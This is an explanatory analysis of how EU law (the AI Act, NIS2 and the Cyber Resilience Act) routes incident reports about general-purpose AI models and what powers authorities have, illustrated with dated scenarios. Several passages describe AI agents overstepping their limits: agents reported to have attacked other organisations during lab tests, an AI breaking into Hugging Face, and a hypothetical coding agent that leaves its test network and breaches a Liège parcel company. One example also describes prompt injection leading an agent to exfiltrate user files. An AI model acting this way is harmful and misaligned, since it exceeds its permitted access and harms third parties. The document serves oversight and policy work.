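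Suppose a report reaches the AI Office on Monday 5 October 2026. Criminals are using a model hosted on the provider's servers to attack hospitals, and the Office thinks the provider's response is too weak. The Commission decides to restrict the model under Article 93(1)(c), acting at each step as early as the law allows. It gives the provider until 23 October to comply in an ordinary case, or one day in an urgent case.

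| Step | Period fixed by law | Ordinary case | Urgent case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office assesses the report | None | 5 October | 5 October |
| Structured dialogue | None (optional) | Skipped | Skipped |
| Provider responds to the planned restriction | At least 10 working days, unless urgent | 6 to 19 October | After the order |
| Commission adopts the restriction | None | 20 October | 5 October |
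| Provider complies | None (Commission sets the deadline) | By 23 October | By 6 October |
| If the provider refuses: Commission sends preliminary findings | None | 26 October | 7 October |
| Provider submits written observations | At least 21 days | 27 October to 16 November | 8 to 28 October |
| Commission imposes a fine | None | 17 November | 29 October |

The law sets only two time periods for this process, and both protect the provider. In practice the Commission would take longer, because someone has to write the grounds for the decision and lawyers have to check them. The Commissioners also have to adopt the decision themselves unless they have delegated it.

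If the provider offered no commitments, the Commission would have to consult the Board, get access to the model and evaluate it before it could order a fix. None of these steps has a time limit. It seems unlikely that the Office could finish them in less than a few weeks.

### Powers over the provider's own AI systems

In July 2026 the legislators gave the Office a second set of powers, over AI systems. Under the amended Article 75(1), the Office alone supervises an AI system if the same company or group developed both the system and its underlying model, as with a frontier AI company's chatbot or coding agent. Exceptions to this rule include products under EU product safety law, systems for critical infrastructure or the administration of justice, and systems that police, border authorities or financial institutions provide. The Office also supervises AI systems that are part of very large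 online platforms and search engines.

These powers have applied since 2 August 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Artificial Intelligence authority governance in Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation*. Most of the procedure is in Articles 75a to 75d. The Commission may add implementing rules on access to the file, and those rules must also specify details of the limitation periods. It does not appear to have adopted any, and its July 2026 rules on proceedings cover only models. The Office can use its powers without the implementing rules.

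These powers are stronger than those over models. The Office can inspect premises and order a company to preserve data. It also has the corrective powers of a market surveillance authority, so it can order a fix without the Article 92 evaluation that Article 93 requires. If the company resists, the Office can charge it up to 5% of average daily turnover for each day of delay. If nothing else would remove a serious risk, Regulation (EU) 2019/1020 also allows an authority to make internet companies restrict access to a website or app, so the Office could act even if the provider refused to cooperate.

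The Office saves time here by skipping the evaluation. The fixed periods are no shorter, and the company has the same right to 10 working days, with the same exception for urgency. The Office must also notify the market surveillance authority of each country where it plans to ban or restrict a system, though it does not have to wait for a reply.

For now, the Office's harder task is to find a breach. The Act's main safety duties for AI systems cover only high-risk systems and do not apply yet. Until they do, the Office can mostly enforce only the bans on certain practices and the transparency rules, and neither covers a coding agent that breaks into a hospital's network. The Office might try to rely on market surveillance law, which also allows action against products that present a risk. But Article 75(1) gives it competence to enforce "the obligations under this Regulation", so a company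 would have a good argument that the Office must first identify an obligation under the Act.

An order about a company's own chatbot would also leave the same model running in other companies' products. To deal with those products through the model's provider, the Office would have to use Article 93.

### Models outside the EU, unreleased or already copied

The location of the servers makes little difference to the Office's legal authority, because the Act applies to any provider that places a model on the EU market, wherever the company is based. But a restriction covers only the EU market. If an attacker in Asia uses an American service against a hospital in Lyon, closing the service to European customers leaves the attacker's account working. A mitigation measure would do more good, because a company that strengthens a model's safeguards would probably do so for all its customers. However,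 mitigation is the measure for which the Commission needs an evaluation.

Article 2(8) of the Act exempts research and testing before a model's release, but not testing in real-world conditions. A Commission official has said that the rules do not apply during testing but do apply if the model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers dispute that the Act covers unreleased models in that situation.

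The official's position makes sense as policy, but it is hard to reconcile with the text of the Act. A company places a model on the market by supplying it for distribution or use in the course of a commercial activity, and a model that breaks out of a test has not been supplied in that way. An argument based on internal use may be stronger. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) treats a model as placed on the market if its provider builds it into its own system and puts that system into service. It makes an exception for models used in purely internal processes, unless they have systemic risk. However, the Act defines putting a system into service for one's own use as use "in the Union", so this argument would not cover a model that runs only in a Californian laboratory.

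Even if the Act applies to a model with no customers, there is nothing to withdraw from the market. The Commission would instead want the company to contain the model better, but it would need an evaluation before it could order this.

The European Commission's guidelines apply all the Act's duties to models with open weights, which anyone can download, if they pose systemic risk. An order can make the provider remove the download page, but it cannot recover copies people have already downloaded. CCIA Europe warned that interim measures could be technically unworkable for open-source models, and this is plainly true once the weights have been downloaded. Most people who run or adapt a copy are also outside Articles 91 to 93. The guidelines treat someone who modifies a model as its provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original.

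If a model's weights are stolen, the most useful thing the Office can obtain from the provider is information about what the stolen copy can do, including without its safeguards. It can learn this by evaluating the provider's copy, and can then warn others.

### The requests of August 2026 and later steps

The Commission used Article 91 within a month of gaining its enforcement powers. Mondaq dates the first requests to Saturday, 29 August 2026. Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) says only that they were sent in late August.

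One set of requests concerned safety, security, independent external evaluations and the monitoring of models after release. The Commission did not name the recipients. Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026) reports that Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's Executive Vice-President for technology, said the requests had not gone to every provider because the Commission had already been in close dialogue with some. Another set went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data or taken part in informal talks. Arab48 reports that these companies' replies were about safety and security, but Mondaq's account, which separates the two sets of requests, seems more reliable.

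In October Virkkunen confirmed that OpenAI and Anthropic had received requests for information after their agents attacked other organisations during tests. Punto Informatico and Constantin call this an investigation, and Euronews ran the headline *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). Legally, a request for information does not open proceedings for a fine, and Arab48 notes that it does not establish an infringement.

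It is unclear whether the two companies received new requests in October or Virkkunen was naming recipients of the August requests. Punto Informatico lists the subjects as safety, external evaluation and monitoring, which match those of the August requests. As of early November 2026, the Commission does not appear to have announced any evaluation, request for measures, interim measure or fine involving a model provider.

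## What national competent authorities receive and what they can do

Member states' market surveillance authorities oversee most products built on general-purpose models. They can take a dangerous product off their national market, but they have no power over the model inside it.

### How a report could arrive

A national authority could hear of an incident from the model's provider or from the AI Office. It could also hear of the same events from another company that makes a high-risk AI system running on the model, since that company has its own duty to report under Article 73.

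A provider that wants to write directly to a national authority may struggle to find an address. Each member state must name a single point of contact for the AI Act, and the Commission publishes the list. In March 2026 the list included eight of the 27 required contact points, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026).

The makers of high-risk systems have clearer instructions. The current text of the European Commission's *Article 73* requires them to report to the market surveillance authorities "of the Member States where that incident occurred". As under the Code of Practice, they have 15 days from learning of the incident, or 10 if someone died and two if it seriously and irreversibly disrupted critical infrastructure. The two-day limit also covers a "widespread infringement", roughly a breach of EU law that harms people in several member states. There is no separate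 deadline for a cybersecurity breach.

A report under Article 73 may contain little information about the model. The maker of an AI system has to report once a link between the system and the harm is reasonably likely, and it may not yet know whether the fault lies in the model or in its own software. Two authorities could each receive a report about a different product and not realise that both products run on the same model. The AI Office would be better placed to notice, especially if the model's provider had also reported.

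This route is not open yet. The rules that define high-risk systems apply from 2 December 2027 to sensitive uses such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The amended Article 111(2), in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), also exempts systems already on the market on those dates until their makers significantly change the design. A company can keep selling new copies of an exempt system. If the system is intended for public authorities, the exemption ends on 2 August 2030. So for at least the next year, a national authority will depend on the model's provider or the AI Office for this kind of news.

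### Which country's authority

Suppose an American company's model contributes to injuries in France, Portugal and Poland, and the company's EU representative is in Ireland. Article 55 does not specify which of the four countries' authorities it would be "appropriate" for the company to tell, but two other rules in the Act suggest an answer.

Under Article 73, the relevant country is the one where the harm occurred. If the exact place is unknown, the Commission's draft guidance uses the business location of the deployer (the organisation using the system), according to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 30*. On this approach, the American company would report to authorities in France, Portugal and Poland. Under Article 75(1a), which covers high-risk systems that the AI Office supervises, the relevant country is instead that of the provider or its representative, which here is Ireland.

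The place of harm seems the better guide for Article 55. The French authority, unlike the Irish one, can act on the products that are injuring people in France. Telling the Irish authority as well would still be sensible, because it has the easiest access to the representative. But if the harm is spread over the whole EU, a company would have to send 27 separate letters, and it could reasonably prefer to send one report to the AI Office and ask it to tell the national authorities.

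### Reporting to the Commission and hearing back

Article 73(11) requires national authorities to notify the Commission of serious incidents, whether or not they have acted on them, but the Commission has no matching duty to notify national authorities of reports about models.

The AI Office does have duties to inform national authorities about AI systems under its own supervision. Besides passing on incident reports, it must copy its formal information requests to the market surveillance authority where the company or its representative is based, and tell that authority before inspecting the company's premises, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Article 75a*. But this information again goes to the authority where the company is based, so if a chatbot from an American company's Dublin subsidiary injured a patient in Porto, Portugal's authority would not receive it.

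Portugal might find out another way. Article 73(8) requires market surveillance authorities to follow the notification procedures in Regulation (EU) 2019/1020, and the same rule applies to the Office's own high-risk cases, but not to reports about models. If the Office restricted a high-risk system because of a serious risk, it would apparently have to issue an alert that every member state could read.

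### Safety Gate and ICSMS

Those notifications go through Safety Gate, the EU's rapid alert system for dangerous products. When an authority acts against a product that poses a serious risk, it enters the product, the risk and the measure, and the alert goes to the Commission and the other member states. Authorities also share a database, the Information and Communication System on Market Surveillance (ICSMS), where they record their checks on products, the test results and any corrective action.

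Neither system was designed to warn about a model. The AI Act provision that extends the word "product" in Regulation (EU) 2019/1020 to AI systems does not mention models. An authority could still issue an alert about a dangerous hospital program and say in the risk description that the fault came from the underlying model. Recipients would then have to work out which other products on their market use that model, and they may lack the provider's knowledge of who its customers are.

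The Commission could also start the exchange itself. The General Product Safety Regulation, which governs Safety Gate, requires the Commission to inform member states when it identifies a product that probably presents a serious risk and that no country has notified. This is the closest EU product law comes to the missing duty, but it concerns consumer products. A consumer chatbot might count as one, although whether standalone software does is debatable. A model that a company supplies to software developers almost certainly doesn't.

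The Commission's justice and consumers department runs Safety Gate, while the AI Office belongs to the department for digital policy. A national authority's notification can therefore reach the Commission without anyone at the AI Office reading it, unless the two departments have arranged to share these alerts.

### Powers over products

Within seven days of an Article 73 report, a market surveillance authority must take the measures that apply to products that present a serious risk. It must ban such a product from the market, or withdraw or recall it if nothing else would remove the risk.

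This deadline conflicts with the company's right to be heard, which normally gives it at least 10 working days to respond. An authority can meet the deadline only if the case is urgent enough to postpone the hearing or the company agrees to act voluntarily. The authority would usually have good grounds for claiming urgency after a death or serious injury, but urgency would be harder to justify for an infringement of fundamental rights that happened months earlier and has stopped.

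An authority can also act without an incident report. The European Commission's *Article 79* covers any AI system that presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, whether or not it is high-risk. An authority with sufficient reason to suspect such a risk must evaluate whether the system complies with the Act, which sets no time limit for the evaluation. If the system does not comply, the authority orders the company to fix, withdraw or recall it within a period of at most 15 working days, or a shorter limit if the product's own safety law sets one.

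If the company does not take adequate action in that time, the authority can restrict or ban the system on its national market. It then notifies the Commission and the other member states, which have three months to object, or 30 days if the case concerns one of the Act's prohibited practices. The measure applies in the meantime. If nobody objects, the measure counts as justified and the other authorities must take appropriate restrictive measures too. If somebody objects, the Commission decides whether the measure was justified, normally within six months of the notification.

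The procedure depends on a breach of the Act, so for now an authority that suspects a coding assistant is dangerous has much the same difficulty as the AI Office does with a company's own agents. Once the high-risk rules apply, Article 82 will let an authority order a company to remove a risk from a high-risk system even if the system complies with every requirement.

### What national authorities can ask for

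Article 88 reserves enforcement of the rules on models to the Commission, so a national authority cannot order a model's provider to fix the model or restrict access to it, and cannot fine the provider for failing to report an incident.

A national competent authority can still ask the provider questions. Under Article 53, providers must keep technical documentation on their models, give it to national competent authorities on request, and cooperate with those authorities as necessary. An American provider's EU representative has a similar duty to cooperate. These duties are weaker than they look because only the Commission can penalise a company that ignores a national authority.

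Before an authority can ask the AI Office for information about a model under the European Commission's *Article 75*, it must be investigating a particular high-risk product and have made "all appropriate efforts" to get the information itself. An unanswered letter to the provider's representative would clearly prove such efforts. A general wish to know whether a reported model is safe would not be enough to justify a request. The Office has 30 days to reply but decides what is relevant, so the authority may receive less than it asked for.

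Article 88(2) lets a market surveillance authority ask the Commission to use its powers over a model's provider when this is necessary and proportionate to help the authority do its work. The authority could, for example, ask the Commission to evaluate the model or restrict its sale. The provision sets no deadline for a reply and does not oblige the Commission to agree.

The Office's four-month deadline applies only to requests about AI systems it supervises. In such a request, the authority must name the company, describe the facts and cite the provisions it thinks the company has breached. The Office must take "utmost account" of the request. The authority must send it through its country's single point of contact, which is difficult if the country hasn't named one.

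Article 75(2) covers general-purpose AI systems that people can use directly for a high-risk purpose. A likely example is an office assistant that an employer can also use to rank job applicants. A national authority that suspects such a system of breaching the Act must evaluate it together with the AI Office and inform the Board and the other authorities. The joint evaluation would be a natural occasion for the Office to share what it knows from incident reports about the model, but Article 75(2) does not require it to.

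National authorities may also have a little direct leverage over model companies. Article 25(4) requires a company that supplies a model for a high-risk system to agree in writing with the system's maker on the information and technical help that the maker needs. In July 2026 the legislators made breaches of this duty punishable by fines. The duty is in the chapter on high-risk systems, outside the Commission's exclusive powers over models, so a national authority could arguably fine a model company that refused to make such an agreement. A fine might get the system's maker the help it needs to diagnose a fault, but it would not repair the model.

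### A fault in a hospital product

A company in Lyon sells software that ranks emergency patients by urgency. It launches the software in December 2027, just after the first high-risk rules take effect, and hospitals in France, Belgium and Portugal buy it. The software sends each patient's symptoms to an American company's model. In January 2028 the American company updates the model, and the software starts ranking some heart attack patients as non-urgent. Patients in Lille and Porto suffer serious harm while they wait. The Lyon company finds out on Monday 10 January.

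The Act lists emergency triage systems as high-risk. If the software is not also a medical device, the Lyon company must report to the French and Portuguese authorities by 25 January. Belgium gets no report because nobody has been hurt there. The hospitals can act sooner than any regulator. Users of a high-risk system must suspend it and tell the maker and the market surveillance authority if they have reason to think it presents a risk.

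If the company reports on Friday 14 January, the French authority could treat the case as urgent, order the company to withdraw the software that day and hear its objections later. Without urgency, the Article 79 procedure would be far slower. If the evaluation took a week, the company would have from 24 January to 4 February to comment. The authority could then issue an order on 7 February and give the company until 28 February to comply, seven weeks after it learned of the injuries.

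| What is still running | Can the French authority stop it? |
|---|---|
| The Lyon company's software in France | Yes, by ordering a fix, a withdrawal or a recall |
| The same software in Belgium and Portugal | Not directly, but the company must correct it across the EU after a French order under Article 79 |
| Another company's triage software in France that uses the same model | Yes, but only after a separate evaluation of that software |
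| The American company's own chatbot, which some doctors use for advice | No, but it can ask the AI Office to act if it suspects a breach of the Act |
| The updated model | No, but it can ask the Commission to use its powers |

The Lyon company could protect its own patients without involving the American company. It could switch to another model, return to the previous version if the supplier still offers it, or have a nurse check every ranking. But the fault would remain for everyone else who uses the model.

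The French authority could write to the American company's representative to ask what the update changed. If it received no useful answer and asked the AI Office for help on 24 January, the Office would have until 23 February to reply. The Lyon company would surely phone its supplier first, but it could also file a complaint about the American company, as the European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026) explains.

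The American company would also have to report to the AI Office, within 15 days of learning that its model was involved if it follows the Code. The Office might then have that report and the notifications from the authorities in Paris and Lisbon, and it would be the only body able to see all three. It could warn Belgium, where hospitals may still be using the software, and every other country with products built on the model.

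Most software that influences diagnosis or treatment is probably a medical device. If the software in this case is one, the report of the injuries would go to the device regulator under medical device law, because Article 73(10) limits AI Act reports about medical devices to infringements of fundamental rights. That law's procedures for withdrawing a dangerous product would also replace those in Article 79 if they protect patients equally well. The device regulator would have no more power over the model than the French AI authority has.

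### How many authorities exist

Member states had to designate their authorities by 2 August 2025. On 17 June 2026, the Future of Life Institute counted nine countries that had designated both a market surveillance authority and a notifying authority. Another 12 had appointed one of the two, had announced a choice or had a bill pending, and six had designated neither. Several more may have finished since.

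The Commission can take a member state to court over delays in setting up its national authorities, and *Market surveillance authorities under AI Act*, a Commission web page, mentions that it may open an infringement procedure. Legislators also postponed the high-risk rules, and the recitals of the Digital Omnibus give these delays as one reason. Most countries therefore still have time to get an authority working before the first Article 73 reports are due, but a model provider's report could arrive in any of the 27 countries at any time.

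Even where authorities exist, a provider may have to choose between several in the same country. *Who Oversees AI in the EU?*, a study of the situation one week before the 2025 deadline, found that countries tended to plan a central notifying authority but divide market surveillance among several bodies. Clyde & Co's *Preparing for enforcement* (2025) reports that some countries were setting up new central bodies while others were giving the work to existing regulators, such as data protection authorities.

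Spain created a new agency, the Spanish Agency for the Supervision of Artificial Intelligence. An agency like this can build a technical staff and is easy for a foreign company to find. Ireland divided the work among more than a dozen existing regulators, including those for data protection, finance and medicines, and planned a central office to coordinate them. An Irish regulator will know the hospitals or banks in its sector well, but a report about a general-purpose model does not obviously belong to any one sector, which makes the central office's coordination important.

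Italy gave market surveillance largely to its National Cybersecurity Agency, which also houses the national CSIRT. If a provider or the AI Office sent the agency a report about a model that attackers were using, the people who could help the victims would be in the same organisation. In Spain and Ireland, the AI authority would have to contact a separate cybersecurity team.

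## How reports reach ENISA and the CSIRTs, and what those bodies can do

National CSIRTs are the best equipped to help during a cyberattack, and they usually hear of an attack from its victim. Neither the AI Act nor the Code of Practice requires anyone to send a report about a model to a CSIRT or to ENISA. Reports do reach them under two cybersecurity laws, but mostly from companies that did not build the model and may not know a model was involved.

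### What the AI Act and the Code provide

Article 55 and Commitment 9 name only the AI Office and national competent authorities as recipients of serious incident reports. A CSIRT that belongs to the same agency as the market surveillance authority, as in Italy, might still see a provider's report. Under recital 78 of the Act, the Commission should cooperate with ENISA on the cybersecurity of AI systems, but the recital does not mention incident reports.

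The AI Act limits overlapping reports about high-risk AI systems. Operators of essential services, such as energy and water companies, must already report disruptions within 24 hours under a separate directive. For those sectors, the Act requires a further report only if the incident violates fundamental rights, according to A&O Shearman's *The European Commission publishes draft guidance for serious AI incidents* (2025). An example is a system managing power supply that discriminates against low-income areas. The Act has no comparable rule for dividing reports about models between AI and cyber authorities.

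### Cooperation between the AI Office and ENISA

The Commission does not appear to have published any agreement between the AI Office and ENISA on sharing incident reports. The nearest thing is the European Commission's *Action Plan on Cybersecurity and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which dates from 7 July and gives ENISA several jobs connected with frontier models:

- By the end of 2026, ENISA should help the Commission write guidance on how providers can give European organisations access to models with advanced cyber capabilities. The guidance will not bind providers.
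- By the same date, ENISA and the Commission's Joint Research Centre should have a secure platform for testing how well such models perform defensive work.
- ENISA should "explore ways" to help AI providers share threat intelligence, meaning information about attackers and their methods.

The threat intelligence work could eventually give AI model companies a direct channel to Europe's cybersecurity bodies, but for now ENISA is only required to explore the possibility.

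The plan keeps ENISA's testing separate from enforcement of the AI Act. ENISA's platform will test whether a model is useful for tasks such as finding flaws or responding to an attack. Judging how well a provider manages its risks takes different skills, according to the plan, so a separate EU evaluation capacity will help the AI Office do that. The European Commission expects the new capacity to operate from 2027. It should produce "early warning signals" when it identifies a risk, but the plan does not specify who will receive them.

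ENISA got access to some of the models in 2026, though slowly. In May, OpenAI offered the Commission access to GPT-5.5 Cyber. A spokesperson named ENISA, the AI Office and the Commission's digital department, including its cybersecurity directorate, as possible recipients, according to The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic*. Nobody had yet decided which of them would get it. Agence Europe's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to its Mythos model* reported that Anthropic made its offer in June, but the two sides still had to agree on secure terms. By 10 September, ENISA had access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and to OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Cyber and GPT-6 Astra, according to Newman's (2026) *Anthropic gives EU cybersecurity agency access to Mythos 5 AI model*.

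ENISA's access to Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra looks voluntary, and the companies could presumably end it. The power to demand access comes from Article 92 and belongs to the Commission. According to IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*, the Commission had promised to obtain access to Mythos "if needed" once its powers began, but there is no public sign that it used them. The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra* therefore seems wrong to present ENISA's access as an early result of Article 55.

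The Next Web notes that it is also unclear what would happen if ENISA found a serious problem. ENISA could tell the AI Office, and presumably would, since the Commission took part in the talks over access. But neither ENISA nor the AI Office has published a procedure for this.

The Commission also has regular contact with the national cyber teams as an observer in the CSIRTs network, where they exchange information. ENISA provides the network's secretariat. The AI Office and the cybersecurity directorate belong to the same Commission department, so the most direct way to get an incident report to a CSIRT may be to call a colleague who already deals with the network. The law permits such calls but does not require them, and there is no public record of how often officials make them.

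### NIS2: the victim reports

Most legally required reports of cyberattacks reach the CSIRTs under NIS2, *Directive (EU) 2022/2555* (2022). It applies mainly to medium-sized and large organisations in 18 sectors, from energy, transport and health to food, chemicals and parcel delivery. Large organisations in the most critical sectors generally count as "essential entities", and most of the others are "important entities". Both must report, but essential entities face stricter supervision. A directive works through national laws, and in July 2026 the European Commission was still calling on member states to put NIS2 into effect "as a matter of urgency".

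Organisations must report significant incidents, which are those that cause or could cause severe disruption to their services, financial loss or considerable damage to others. Article 23 sets out the steps:

1. Within 24 hours of becoming aware of the incident, the victim sends an early warning to its CSIRT, or to a national cyber authority that must forward it to the CSIRT. Where relevant, the warning indicates whether the victim suspects a malicious act and whether the incident could affect other countries.
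2. The CSIRT or authority replies, within 24 hours where possible, with initial feedback. It also gives advice on limiting the damage if the victim asks for it.
3. Within 72 hours of becoming aware, the victim sends a fuller notification. This covers the severity and impact of the incident and any available "indicators of compromise", which are traces such as suspicious files or network addresses that other organisations can search for.
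4. Within a month of that notification, the victim sends a final report on the likely root cause and the measures taken. If the incident is still going on, it sends a progress report instead and the final report later.

If an incident concerns two or more member states, the CSIRT, the cyber authority or the country's NIS2 contact point must inform the other affected states and ENISA without undue delay. The directive requires this only "where appropriate", but it names cross-border incidents as the main case.

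ENISA learns of other incidents through anonymised summaries that each country sends every three months. Every six months, ENISA shares its findings with the CSIRTs network and the Cooperation Group, a policy forum that includes the Commission. An AI Office official relying on this route would learn of a wave of AI attacks months later, and only through aggregate statistics.

NIS2 also restricts what a CSIRT can tell the AI Office about a victim. Article 2(13) allows authorities to exchange confidential information with the Commission under the directive only where this is necessary to apply it. Helping the AI Office investigate a model company is not obviously part of applying NIS2. The CSIRT could still share technical traces that do not identify the victim.

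### When an AI company falls under NIS2

NIS2 has no category for AI companies, so a model provider falls under it only if it fits another category, most likely cloud computing. A company that rents out servers plainly qualifies, but it is less clear whether a company that answers prompts over the internet does. The directive defines a cloud service as one that gives on-demand access to "a scalable and elastic pool of shareable computing resources", and its recitals include software that runs on the supplier's servers. A hosted model fits that description fairly well, though a provider could object that its customers receive answers and do not administer any computing resources.

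A provider covered by NIS2 has to report incidents that have a significant impact on its own services, which does not include every attack its model carries out. If the model breaks into a hospital's systems while the provider's systems work normally, the hospital has to report the incident, but the provider probably does not.

Weight theft is different because it is an attack on the provider itself. The Commission's implementing rules for cloud companies, Regulation (EU) 2024/2690, treat the theft of trade secrets as a significant incident. In the earlier example, the provider discovers the theft on 20 March. If it counts as a cloud company, it must warn a CSIRT by 21 March, four days before its first report to the AI Office is due.

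A cloud company deals with the EU country where it mainly makes its decisions on cybersecurity risks. If it makes them outside the EU, it deals with the country where it carries out its cybersecurity operations or, failing that, the country where it has the EU office with the most staff. A company with no EU office must appoint a representative in an EU country where it offers services, and that country then has jurisdiction.

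A provider outside NIS2 can still contact a CSIRT, because Article 30 lets any organisation voluntarily report significant incidents, cyber threats and near misses. Reporting creates no extra obligations for the sender, but the CSIRT may deal with mandatory reports first. If a provider's model has just attacked someone, a voluntary report seems to be the quickest lawful way to warn people who can help, and it does not depend on the AI Office.

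### The Cyber Resilience Act: the software maker reports

The Cyber Resilience Act covers makers of "products with digital elements", meaning hardware and software on the EU market. Its reporting duties began on 11 September 2026, more than a year before its full security requirements apply, according to NCSC Ireland's *EU Cyber Resilience Act*. The reporting duties also cover products that were already on sale.

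The maker reports through a single online platform that ENISA runs. ENISA's *Frequently Asked Questions* describes two kinds of reportable event. One is an actively exploited vulnerability, which is a flaw that reliable evidence shows a malicious actor has used without the system owner's permission. The other is an incident with a severe impact on the product's security.

The maker first has to choose a CSIRT, normally the one in the country where it takes most decisions about its products' cybersecurity. A maker with no main establishment in the EU looks first to the country where its authorised representative acts for the most products, then to its importers, its distributors and finally its users. A maker that picks the wrong CSIRT may have to submit the notification again.

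The maker must send an early warning within 24 hours of becoming aware of the event and a fuller notification within 72 hours. The final report on an exploited flaw is due within 14 days of a fix or other mitigation becoming available, and the final report on a severe incident within a month of the 72-hour notification.

The CSIRT and ENISA normally see each notification at the same time. The CSIRT must then "without delay, disseminate" it to other CSIRTs (Springlex, *Article 16 Establishment of a single reporting platform*). According to the European Commission, these are the CSIRTs in every country where the product is available. CSIRTs also give market surveillance authorities the information they need to enforce the Act. Under Article 17, ENISA may pass a notification to EU-CyCLONe, the network of national cyber crisis authorities, if it is relevant to handling a large-scale incident.

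A CSIRT may delay sharing a report in particularly exceptional circumstances, for example if sharing it more widely would make an attack on an unrepaired flaw more likely. The Commission's delegated regulation, reproduced by Springlex (2026), limits the delay to what is "strictly necessary". The maker can also claim exceptional circumstances in its 72-hour notification. ENISA then gets only partial information until the CSIRT releases the rest.

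The platform does not yet accept voluntary reports. It also has no interface for automated filing, so companies have to enter each notification by hand, which could become a nuisance if attackers use AI to exploit flaws faster.

### When a model is part of a product

A coding agent that developers install on their laptops is a software product. The Act's definition also covers a product's "remote data processing solutions", which are functions the product needs that run on remote servers. If the company that makes the agent also developed the hosted model behind it, the model is probably part of the product.

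A start-up that builds an app on another company's model would not normally be responsible for that model under the Cyber Resilience Act. Sorena's *FAQ EU Cyber Resilience Act*, a vendor's summary of draft Commission guidance, explains that responsibility depends mainly on who designed and developed the remote software. A general-purpose service from another company normally does not count as part of the product. The Commission published its final guidance on 27 July 2026, and its details may differ from the draft. A chatbot that people use only through a website seems to fall outside the Act.

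Even if a model is part of a product, the product's maker reports only events that concern the product's own security. If an attacker hides instructions in a web page, and a coding agent reads them and sends the user's files to the attacker, the attacker seems to have exploited a flaw in the agent. If a criminal persuades a chatbot to write attack code, the case for reporting is weaker, because the chatbot's own data and functions remain secure. If an agent breaks into a company through a flaw in the company's remote-access software, that software's maker has to report.

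### The forwarding rules compared

| | AI Act, Article 55 | NIS2, Article 23 | Cyber Resilience Act, Articles 14 and 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Model provider | Organisation under attack | Maker of the product |
| First recipient | AI Office and, "as appropriate", national competent authorities | CSIRT or cyber authority | CSIRT and ENISA |
| Must the recipient pass it on? | No | Yes, where appropriate, especially in cross-border cases | Yes |
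| To whom? | No rule | Other affected states and ENISA | CSIRTs wherever the product is available |
| How fast? | No rule | Without undue delay | Without delay |
| Permitted delay | No rule | No specific exception | Only in exceptional circumstances, for as long as strictly necessary |

The Cyber Resilience Act requires a CSIRT to have a reason for keeping a report to itself, while the AI Act lets the AI Office do so without giving one. The Cyber Resilience Act also specifies which countries should be told about a report, which Article 55 of the AI Act does not.

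The same rule would not suit every report about a model. Most general-purpose models are available throughout the EU, so all 27 countries would get the reports about them, including reports about discrimination or mental health that a cyber team could not act on. Sending out more copies would also make leaks more likely. A duty to send the technical details of cyberattacks to ENISA and the affected countries' CSIRTs would avoid most of these problems, and the Cyber Resilience Act shows that EU legislators can write such a duty.

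### A model breaks into a parcel company

A software firm leaves an American company's coding agent running over a weekend to test the firm's own network. The agent goes outside that network and breaks into a parcel company in Liège through a previously unknown flaw in a Finnish maker's remote-access software. The parcel company discovers the attack at 09:00 on Monday 9 November 2026, when deliveries stop in Belgium and Luxembourg. Its technicians find the flaw and tell the Finnish maker at 15:00 on Wednesday 11 November. The American company finds the agent's activity in its logs on Monday 16 November.

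| Who must report | Law | To whom | By when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parcel company | NIS2 | Belgian CSIRT | Early warning by 09:00 on 10 November, notification by 09:00 on 12 November, final report within a month of the notification |
| Parcel company, if the attack put people at risk by exposing their personal data | General Data Protection Regulation | Belgian data protection authority | Within 72 hours of learning of the data breach |
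| Finnish software maker | Cyber Resilience Act | Finnish CSIRT and ENISA | Early warning by 15:00 on 12 November, notification by 15:00 on 14 November, final report within 14 days of a fix |
| American model provider | AI Act, and the Code if it has signed | AI Office and, "as appropriate", national competent authorities | First report by 21 November under the Code, or "without undue delay" under the Act alone |

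The American company owes no NIS2 report if its own services kept running, and no Cyber Resilience Act report if the agent had no security flaw or security incident of its own. The Finnish maker may also have an excuse, because its duty to report depends on a "malicious actor" having exploited the flaw, and there may be no malicious person behind an agent that strays from a test. But on 11 November the attack would look like the work of criminals, and a cautious maker would report it anyway, since other agents could find the same flaw.

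The law requires the Finnish CSIRT to pass the notification to every country where the remote-access software is available, including Belgium, unless it has grounds for delay. The Belgian CSIRT would then know about both the victim and the flaw through the two cyber channels.

The AI Office's information has no such connection. By 21 November it should know which agent carried out the attack and, from the provider's logs, perhaps which other networks the agent entered. The Belgian CSIRT would by then have known about the attack for up to 12 days, possibly without knowing that a model was behind it. Hugging Face likewise told the police about its July breach before either side knew who was responsible, according to European DIGITAL SME Alliance's *After an AI broke into Hugging Face*. Neither the AI Office nor the CSIRT would have to tell the other what it knew.

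The most likely formal meeting point is EU-CyCLONe. NIS2 classes an incident as large-scale if it has a significant impact on at least two member states, so a long stoppage in Belgium and Luxembourg might qualify. For such incidents, the Commission takes part in the network as a member rather than an observer. But EU-CyCLONe might meet on 11 November, before anyone in Brussels knows about the agent. The simplest remedy would be for the American company to send its logs to the Belgian CSIRT as a voluntary report on 16 November.

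### Who can help, warn or give orders

The bodies that might receive this information have very different powers under the European Union directive and related laws:

| | Help victims | Scan systems | Warn | Coordinate | Give binding orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ENISA | Through member states, at their request | No general power | Yes, with advisories and a vulnerability database | Runs the secretariats of the CSIRTs network and EU-CyCLONe | No |
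| CSIRTs | Yes | Yes, on request, or of public-facing systems if the scan is harmless | Yes, in near real time if possible | Yes, with other CSIRTs and on the disclosure of flaws | In some countries, an order to inform the public |
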